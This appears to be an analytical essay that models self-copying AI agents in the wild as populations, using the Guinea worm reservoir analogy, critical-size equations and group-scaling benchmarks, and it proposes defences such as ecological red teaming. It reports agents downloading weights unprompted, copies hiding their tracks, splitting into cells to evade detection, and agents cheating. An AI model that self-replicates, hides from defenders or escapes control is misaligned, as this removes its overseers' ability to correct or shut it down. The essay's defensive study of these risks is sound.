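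Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch mainly from drinking water, has an animal reservoir. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*, by Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues, describes a campaign that cut human cases from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 14 in 2023. In 2024 there were 15 human cases and 664 infected animals, mostly dogs. Human cases fell to ten in 2025, according to The Carter Center's *10 Guinea Worm Cases Reported Last Year, Lowest on Record* (2026), while animal infections rose slightly. Since 2023, the World Health Organization's definition of eradication has required the worm to be absent from animals as well as people for three years.

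The campaign against Guinea worm has controlled the disease very well, but the reservoir has repeatedly set back eradication. Cameroon reported no cases after 1997, and the World Health Organization certified it free of the worm in 2007. The worm returned from neighbouring Chad. Cameroon detected it in 2019, but a slow response let it establish itself again.

The three-year rule works because the worm takes 10 to 14 months to develop, so three quiet years cover about three generations. Stored AI copies have no such limit on how long they can stay dormant. If a single stored copy has a 0.001 chance per day of being started, it has about a one-in-three chance of staying dormant for three years. Defenders would have to wait about eight years for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it start. For AI agents, a quiet period is some evidence of how often copies start, but very weak evidence of whether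 any remain.

### What public weights do to the goal

Agents built on downloadable models look much more like Guinea worm than smallpox. Nobody can delete every copy of a weights file that thousands of people have downloaded, or even list the people who have it, so w is practically zero for the weights themselves.

A stored agent is more than a weights file. In the tests by Air and colleagues, a full copy consisted of weights, the agent software and a prompt. The software is often public too, so the only part specific to a self-copying agent may be a short prompt, and someone who has never seen the original could write another. Deleting every stored copy of one agent would therefore not remove the risk of reintroduction. In the model, aD becomes the rate at which people anywhere launch such agents, which defenders can reduce but can't detect by searching disks.

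Some agents in those tests, most often Claude Opus 4.6, worked out that the model they had to install was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face without being prompted. A stored agent could likewise be a small text file that downloads its weights when it starts. If it could also choose a newer model than the one it was stored with, it would restart more capable than when it was stored. Removing weights from public sites would delay the agent only until it found another source.

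If a developer has kept a model's weights secret and nobody has stolen them, retiring the model makes it possible in principle to eradicate the agents that depend on that model alone. A single theft of the weights would permanently end this possibility.

Haydon and colleagues describe three ways to manage a disease with a reservoir. Health officials can protect the target population directly, block transmission from the reservoir to the target, or attack the reservoir itself. Eradication requires attacking the reservoir, which isn't possible when a model's weights are public. Defenders can still use the first two approaches, for example by deleting running copies, closing weaknesses on hosts and checking the identity of customers who rent processors, but they have to continue indefinitely.

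### Is self-sustaining AI a point of no return?

Segerie argued that AI able to replicate and fully adapt in the wild would be beyond the point of no return. The original model would be on file-sharing networks, where nobody could delete it. Shutting down the internet would starve cities, because the world's logistics depend on it. Restarting every cloud provider wouldn't be enough, because individuals could launch the model again or the agent could hibernate on local computers. He gave a 60 per cent chance that this would begin an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

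The argument combines a claim about eradication with a claim about control. The eradication claim seems right, even if no agent is in the wild yet. The Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests are already public, so it is arguably too late to ensure that no such agent could ever start. The irreversible step is the release of a capable enough model, which may happen long before anybody notices a population of copies.

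A single surviving copy can restart lasting spread only if R is above 1 when the agent comes back. If R is below 1, each restart produces a short chain and the number of running copies stays near aD/(d − b). Conficker persisted for six years without recovering, and Guinea worm has persisted in dogs while human cases stayed at 15 or fewer a year. Segerie expected early versions of these agents to be "very dumb" and thought society could probably stop them if they caused enough disruption.

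His critics mostly dispute how much the population would matter. One reply is that the millions of models people deliberately use for sensitive work are a bigger worry than escaped agents. Another is that without widespread robots, escaped agents couldn't take control of the physical world, although they might cause a disaster by damaging banking, connected devices and trust in computers as badly as a major solar flare would. These replies are reasonable about the scale of the danger, but they don't settle whether defenders could reverse the spread.

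The better defence of Segerie's position is that a controlled population can still adapt to escape control. With the numbers used above, five running copies make about 146 new ones a year. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one in 1,000 acquires a way of hiding that its own copies inherit, and that hidden copies are lost at only 1 per cent per day. The probability that a lasting hidden line starts is then about 12 per cent in any given year and about 72 per cent over ten years. Doubling the removal rate to 0.2 lowers the yearly figure to about 2 per cent, and halving the number of launches halves the number of new copies that could adapt. The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. If it is much higher for agents that can reason about why earlier copies were deleted, control might last only a few months.

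## Critical population size: when large populations outgrow removal

The models so far assume that R doesn't depend on N, the number of running copies. In practice, R might rise with N, because defenders may not have enough staff to delete many copies quickly or because copies may get better at copying themselves when they work together. R can then be below 1 for a small population and above 1 for a large one. The size at which R passes 1 is the critical population size.

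Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. The effect is strong if small populations shrink and only large ones grow. Under a weak Allee effect, animals also do better in larger groups, but even a small population can grow.

### When defenders run out of staff

Suppose defenders can delete at most K copies per day. A population of N copies makes bN new ones per day, so it grows if bN is above K, which means

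N > K/b

If defenders can delete 50 copies a day and each copy makes 0.1 new ones a day, the critical size is 500. For a population above or below it, the size after t days is

N(t) = K/b + (N(0) − K/b)e^(bt)

as long as defenders always have another copy to work on. A population of 400 disappears in 16 days, whereas one of 600 grows to about 2,500 in 30 days.

The usual removal rate applies while the population is small. Suppose defenders delete a quarter of all copies per day, up to a limit of 50 per day. They reach that limit at 200 copies, and above that size the share they delete falls as the population grows.

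| Running copies | Share deleted per day | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 25% | 0.4 |
| 300 | 17% | 0.6 |
| 500 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 10.0 |

Defenders who had contained several outbreaks of 100 copies would have measured an R of 0.4 each time, but they could infer almost nothing from those measurements about an outbreak of 1,000 copies.

The limit K depends on how much work each deletion takes. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that to shut off a rogue agent, people have to trace a harmful act to it, find the hardware it runs on and who is responsible for it, and have some way to force a shutdown. If this takes an investigator half a day per copy, 25 investigators can delete 50 copies a day. If they instead close accounts that hold ten copies each,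 and still handle 50 cases a day, K is 500 copies a day and the critical size rises to 5,000.

Faster copying lowers the critical size. In Palisade's simulator, the population grew at 0.79 per hour. At that rate, a team that deletes 50 copies a day would lose control of any population above two copies. Deletion by human staff therefore gives a usefully large critical size only when copying is slow.

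Late discovery hurts defenders more when their staff is limited than it did in the tracing model, where they could follow every branch at once. With a limit of 50 deletions a day and 0.2 new copies per copy per day, the critical size is 250, which an undetected population reaches after about 28 days. Defenders who start on day 20 face about 55 copies and can delete them all, but those who start on day 30 face about 400 and would need more staff to do so.

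Defenders also need to add more staff the longer they wait. In the first example, shrinking a population of 1,000 takes more than 100 deletions a day. If defenders keep deleting 50 a day, they will need more than 150 a day after a week and more than 1,000 a day after a month. It is much cheaper to add staff early, or to write software that does the deletions.

But a critical size can also help defenders, because a single sweep that misses some copies can still end the spread if it brings the population below that size. A one-off operation that removes 80 per cent of 2,000 copies leaves 400, which the usual 50 deletions a day then eliminate in 16 days. Background losses, such as copies whose accounts run out of money, also help because they take no staff time. If 1 per cent of copies are lost this way each day, the critical size in the first example rises from 500 to about 556.

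### Copies that work together

The second cause is the subject of the main model in Crawley and Tanaka's paper. In their baseline, each copy makes its own attempt to set up others. In the main model, all N copies work on a single joint attempt, which takes τ days and succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κN copies, and over the same period μN copies are lost. The population therefore changes at the rate

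τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

The population grows if the success rate p(N) is above μ/κ. This threshold is the same as for independent agents, but p now depends on the number of copies, N.

Crawley and Tanaka treat the agents' attempt to copy themselves as a search through a tree of possible actions. At each step the agents have several options, and only some lead to a working copy. Crawley and Tanaka assume that searching one level deeper solves a fixed fraction of the cases that still fail, and that each extra level multiplies the work by a fixed factor. The chance of failure therefore falls as a power of the work done.

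They then assume that the work grows in proportion to the number of copies. This requires the copies to search mostly different branches and share what they find. If a test with N_ref copies succeeded with probability p_ref, a population of N copies succeeds with probability

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−g)

The collaboration gain, g, measures how fast the failure rate falls as the population grows. Each doubling of the population multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−g). For example, if one more level takes ten times the work and solves about 8 per cent of the remaining failures, g is about 0.035. Doubling the population then removes only 2.4 per cent of failures.

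Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives the critical size

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/g)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 copies succeed 10 per cent of the time, the critical success rate is 20 per cent, and g is 0.035. The ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, so the critical size is 16 × 28.9, or about 463 copies.

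| Copies working together | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 64 | 14% | 0.71 |
| 256 | 18% | 0.92 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 |

A laboratory that tested 16 copies would see the population halve each generation and might conclude that the model is safe. The same model would be above the threshold in a group of 1,000, although no individual agent would be more capable. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If a group that large began copying itself, it would start far above the critical size in this example. A critical size therefore protects people much better against small escapes than against a large group that a company is already running.

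### How firm is the number 463?

Since g is small, small changes to the other numbers move the critical size a long way.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
| --- | --- |
| None | 463 |
| 16 copies succeed 12 per cent of the time instead of 10 | 244 |
| 16 copies succeed 15 per cent of the time | 90 |
| Share of copies lost per attempt rises by a tenth | 950 |
| Share lost rises by half | 21,000 |
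| Share lost doubles | 1.7 million |

In this model, a modest improvement in deletion can raise the critical size above what most populations reach. A modestly better AI model can reverse much of that increase, so Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to re-estimate the critical size for every new generation.

Their equation describes the average population, which can hold steady under joint attempts while a typical population shrinks. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, so a successful attempt multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failed one by 0.8. At the critical size, one attempt in five succeeds, and one success and four failures multiply the population by 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.74. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations grow a lot. A typical population holds steady only if the success rate is about 27.5 per cent, which requires about 7,800 copies instead of 463. If κ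 and μ are both ten times smaller, each success changes the population less, and about 620 copies are enough.

Luck can also help a population that is below the critical size. In the first case, 300 copies have a 19 per cent chance of succeeding on their next attempt, which would take them to 540. The critical size is better understood as a range in which growth becomes likely than as a sharp line.

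The model also depends heavily on the assumption that a success adds copies in proportion to the population. Crawley and Tanaka say this fits cases where a joint success lets every copy set up others in parallel. If a success instead opens one account with room for 100 copies, and 20 per cent of copies are lost per attempt, the population settles at about 73 copies, and one that starts larger shrinks to that size. Whether cooperation produces a takeoff therefore depends on what the agents gain by succeeding as well as on how often they succeed.

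### What tests of groups show

To see whether g might be realistic, Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software vulnerability. OpenAI reported success rates for 1, 4 and 16 agents at five reasoning-effort settings. The critical sizes below come from putting each fitted g into the example and leaving everything else unchanged.

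| Reasoning effort | Fitted g | Critical size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.025 | 1,800 |
| Medium | 0.044 | 230 |
| High | 0.043 | 250 |
| Extra high | 0.027 | 1,300 |
| Maximum | 0.069 | 90 |

The range is wide because the gains behind it are small. Going from one agent to 16 removed between 7 and 17 per cent of the failures, depending on the setting. Each fit uses only three data points, and OpenAI didn't report the number of trials or the margins of error. g also doesn't rise steadily with effort, so much of the variation could be noise. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the data don't contradict their formula.

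The benchmark also measures only one step towards a working copy, exploiting a known weakness. GPT-5.6 scored 71.2 per cent on SEC-Bench Pro, according to IT Brief UK, while the worked example assumes 10 per cent. A lower rate for the whole process is plausible, but nobody has measured it for groups. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the fitted values of g were much higher, at 0.11 to 0.33. These would put the critical size between about 23 and 45 copies, but searching the web is even less like copying.

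The largest test of group size comes from software engineering. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents rebuild complex programs from scratch in six hours, without a central agent assigning work. Averaged over five programs, the share of tests passed rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 28.8 per cent with 128. For pandoc, one of the five, it rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 55.1 per cent with 1,024. The share of tests a program passes isn't the chance that an attempt succeeds, but if it were, g would be about 0.026 for the average and 0.056 for pandoc, both within the range from the security benchmark.

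Larger groups also worked faster, which may matter more for copying than their final scores. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30 per cent of tests within 30 minutes, 32 agents within an hour, and eight agents within an hour and a half. If copying attempts sped up in the same way and defenders deleted a fixed share of copies per day, a group of 128 would lose a third as many copies per attempt as a group of eight, so its R would be three times as high even with the same success rate. Crawley and Tanaka's main model omits this effect because it keeps the length of an attempt and the loss during it constant.

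Naam, a technology writer, makes a similar argument about speed in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. He argues that more agents solve many problems sooner but add little ability to solve harder ones, and that these gains look logarithmic or weaker. He is writing about AI research, but groups probably help more with copying, because it requires only finding a method that works.

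*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives some support for this distinction. The study tested 13 open-weight models in teams of up to 30. On tasks where one correct answer is enough, the chance that at least one agent had it rose by 5 to 20 percentage points with team size. Voting realised almost none of this gain, because it doesn't identify which member is right. Copying agents wouldn't need to vote, since an attempt has succeeded if the new copy runs.

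The gain may also grow as developers train agents to cooperate. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools to message each other. In *s³* (2026), researchers trained agents in groups of four, and these agents kept their advantage over agents without this training in groups of up to 12, though all the methods did poorly at 16. If training doubled g in the worked example from 0.035 to 0.07, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 86.

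### Bottlenecks and congestion

Crawley and Tanaka also calculated that the critical size in their example rises from 463 to 1,714 if useful work grows more slowly than the population, for instance because copies repeat each other's searches. This correction doesn't apply to a g fitted to groups of different sizes, because such a fit already includes the duplicated work.

In another variant, a shared bottleneck, such as a single agent that checks everyone's results, limits how much useful work the population can do. If the bottleneck takes effect at around 1,500 copies, the critical size is about 550, but a critical size exists only if g is above about 0.026. Below that, the success rate levels off before it reaches 20 per cent, and no population can grow, whatever its size. The lowest of the five fitted values of g, 0.025, is just below this threshold.

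*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) suggests why such a ceiling might be common. It estimates how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and for some teams that number has a hard ceiling. Copies of one agent might be an extreme case, because they share weights and probably make the same mistakes. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation tasks, biases shared by a model's samples accounted for about 87 per cent of the squared error.

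If coordination takes so much effort that extra copies reduce the useful work, large populations stop growing. In Crawley and Tanaka's version, where useful work peaks at 1,500 copies, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. Larger ones shrink, so a population that passes the lower limit settles at about 2,610.

Studies of small teams of agents have found that performance rises and then falls as teams grow. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a single agent based on GPT-5-mini solved 38 of 89 tasks at least once in three runs, a medium-sized team solved 47, and a large team solved 39. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same rise and fall, and also that the amount of text the agents process grows with the square of their number.

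However, congestion is probably weak protection. Crawley and Tanaka note that it limits a population only if the copies cannot avoid it. If the extra copies could stand idle or split into separate groups, useful work would level off instead of falling. Zhan and colleagues still saw gains at 1,024 agents after removing the central coordinator, so how large a team can usefully grow seems to depend on how it is organised.

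### Are larger populations easier to find?

Large populations might also attract more attention, which would help defenders. In the online debate over Segerie's essay, one critic argued that agents become easier to detect and shut down as their numbers grow. He said that a group spending millions of dollars on computing would in effect be a large criminal organisation, and law enforcement would have many ways to find it. He thought it would be hard to stop agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing.

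Another participant replied that the agents could operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each handling its own security. Governments have rarely eliminated insurgent groups or hacker networks completely, even with great effort. He agreed that the world could limit the agents to a small share of all processors, and claimed only that shutting all of them down might be difficult. Others doubted that anyone would make a serious effort against agents that behaved like small companies and caused no obvious harm.

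A simple model shows that both sides may be right. Suppose the removal rate rises with the population, from d₀ for the first copies, by h for every additional copy. Then

dN/dt = (b − d₀ − hN)N

If b is above d₀, the population grows until it reaches (b − d₀)/h and stays there. With b at 0.2, d₀ at 0.1 and h at 0.0001, it settles at 1,000 copies, and doubling h halves that number. Detection that improves as the population grows therefore limits its size, as the critic expected, but can't eliminate it, because removal slows again as the copies become fewer. To eliminate it, defenders have to raise d₀, the rate at which they remove copies from a small population.

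What detection responds to also matters. If it responds to the size of each cell, 100 cells that avoid drawing attention to each other could hold 100,000 copies in this example. But splitting up has a drawback if copies benefit from working together. In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a cell of 200 that shares nothing with other cells is below the critical size and shrinks.

Crawley and Tanaka mention that the share of copies lost could rise with N, but they don't work out the result. If, in their example with κ at 1, the share lost per attempt starts at 20 per cent and rises by one percentage point for every additional 1,000 copies, the population grows only between about 570 and 7,400 copies. If the share rises by more than about 2.2 points per 1,000, no population can grow. The agents would have to be numerous enough to succeed but few enough to escape attention, and a fairly modest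 increase in detection would leave no size that meets both conditions.

There is little evidence on whether detection would rise like this. Somebody is more likely to discover at least one copy in a larger population, but the removal rate per copy rises only if one discovery makes the others easier to find. The agents might help with detection. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a Google DeepMind test in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures and shared a message board. Within an hour, some had found a way to cheat and passed it on, but others audited the false proofs, warned their peers and lodged complaints.

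If each copy independently had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting the group to humans, a population of 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one report. But copies of the same agent probably wouldn't decide independently. A large group can also avoid early discovery, and the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face divided up the work of hiding their tracks, according to CBS News' *What is an “AI swarm,” and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*.

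### Finding the critical size in advance

Crawley and Tanaka propose that laboratories test for population growth before deploying large groups of agents. In these tests, which they call "ecological red teaming", a laboratory would measure how the success rate of hacking or self-copying changes as a group grows in controlled environments, and estimate the critical size from the results. It would then raise the number of deployed agents gradually, which they call "population pacing", and keep it below the critical size.

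The case for larger tests is strong, because the public data found so far on groups of agents doing security tasks stop at 16 agents. In the worked example, 64 copies would succeed about 13 per cent of the time if g were 0.025 and 18 per cent if it were 0.069. These two values of g imply critical sizes that differ by a factor of 20, but telling them apart reliably would take several hundred runs with 64 agents each.

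Laboratory tests also can't measure μ, the share of copies that people outside would remove, or κ, the number of copies that a success would make room for. Changing μ by half moved the critical size from 463 to 21,000, so an estimate that assumes the wrong removal rate could be useless. Population pacing limits only the companies that adopt it, and anyone can run as many copies of an open-weight model as they can pay for.

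In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose assessing the risks of AI with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derive three from models of populations and ecosystems. For self-copying agents, one useful indicator would be the growth rate per copy at different population sizes. A shrinking population loses the same percentage every day if R doesn't depend on its size, but if there is a critical size, the percentage rises as the population gets smaller. In the example with 50 deletions a day, 400 copies shrink by 2.5 per cent a day, and 200 copies by 15 per cent.

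Defenders could look for this pattern in outbreaks they have already contained. A single outbreak wouldn't be enough, because the same pattern would appear if defenders got better at deleting copies over time. Comparing outbreaks of different sizes under the same defences would separate the two explanations and give some warning of a critical size before any population reached it.
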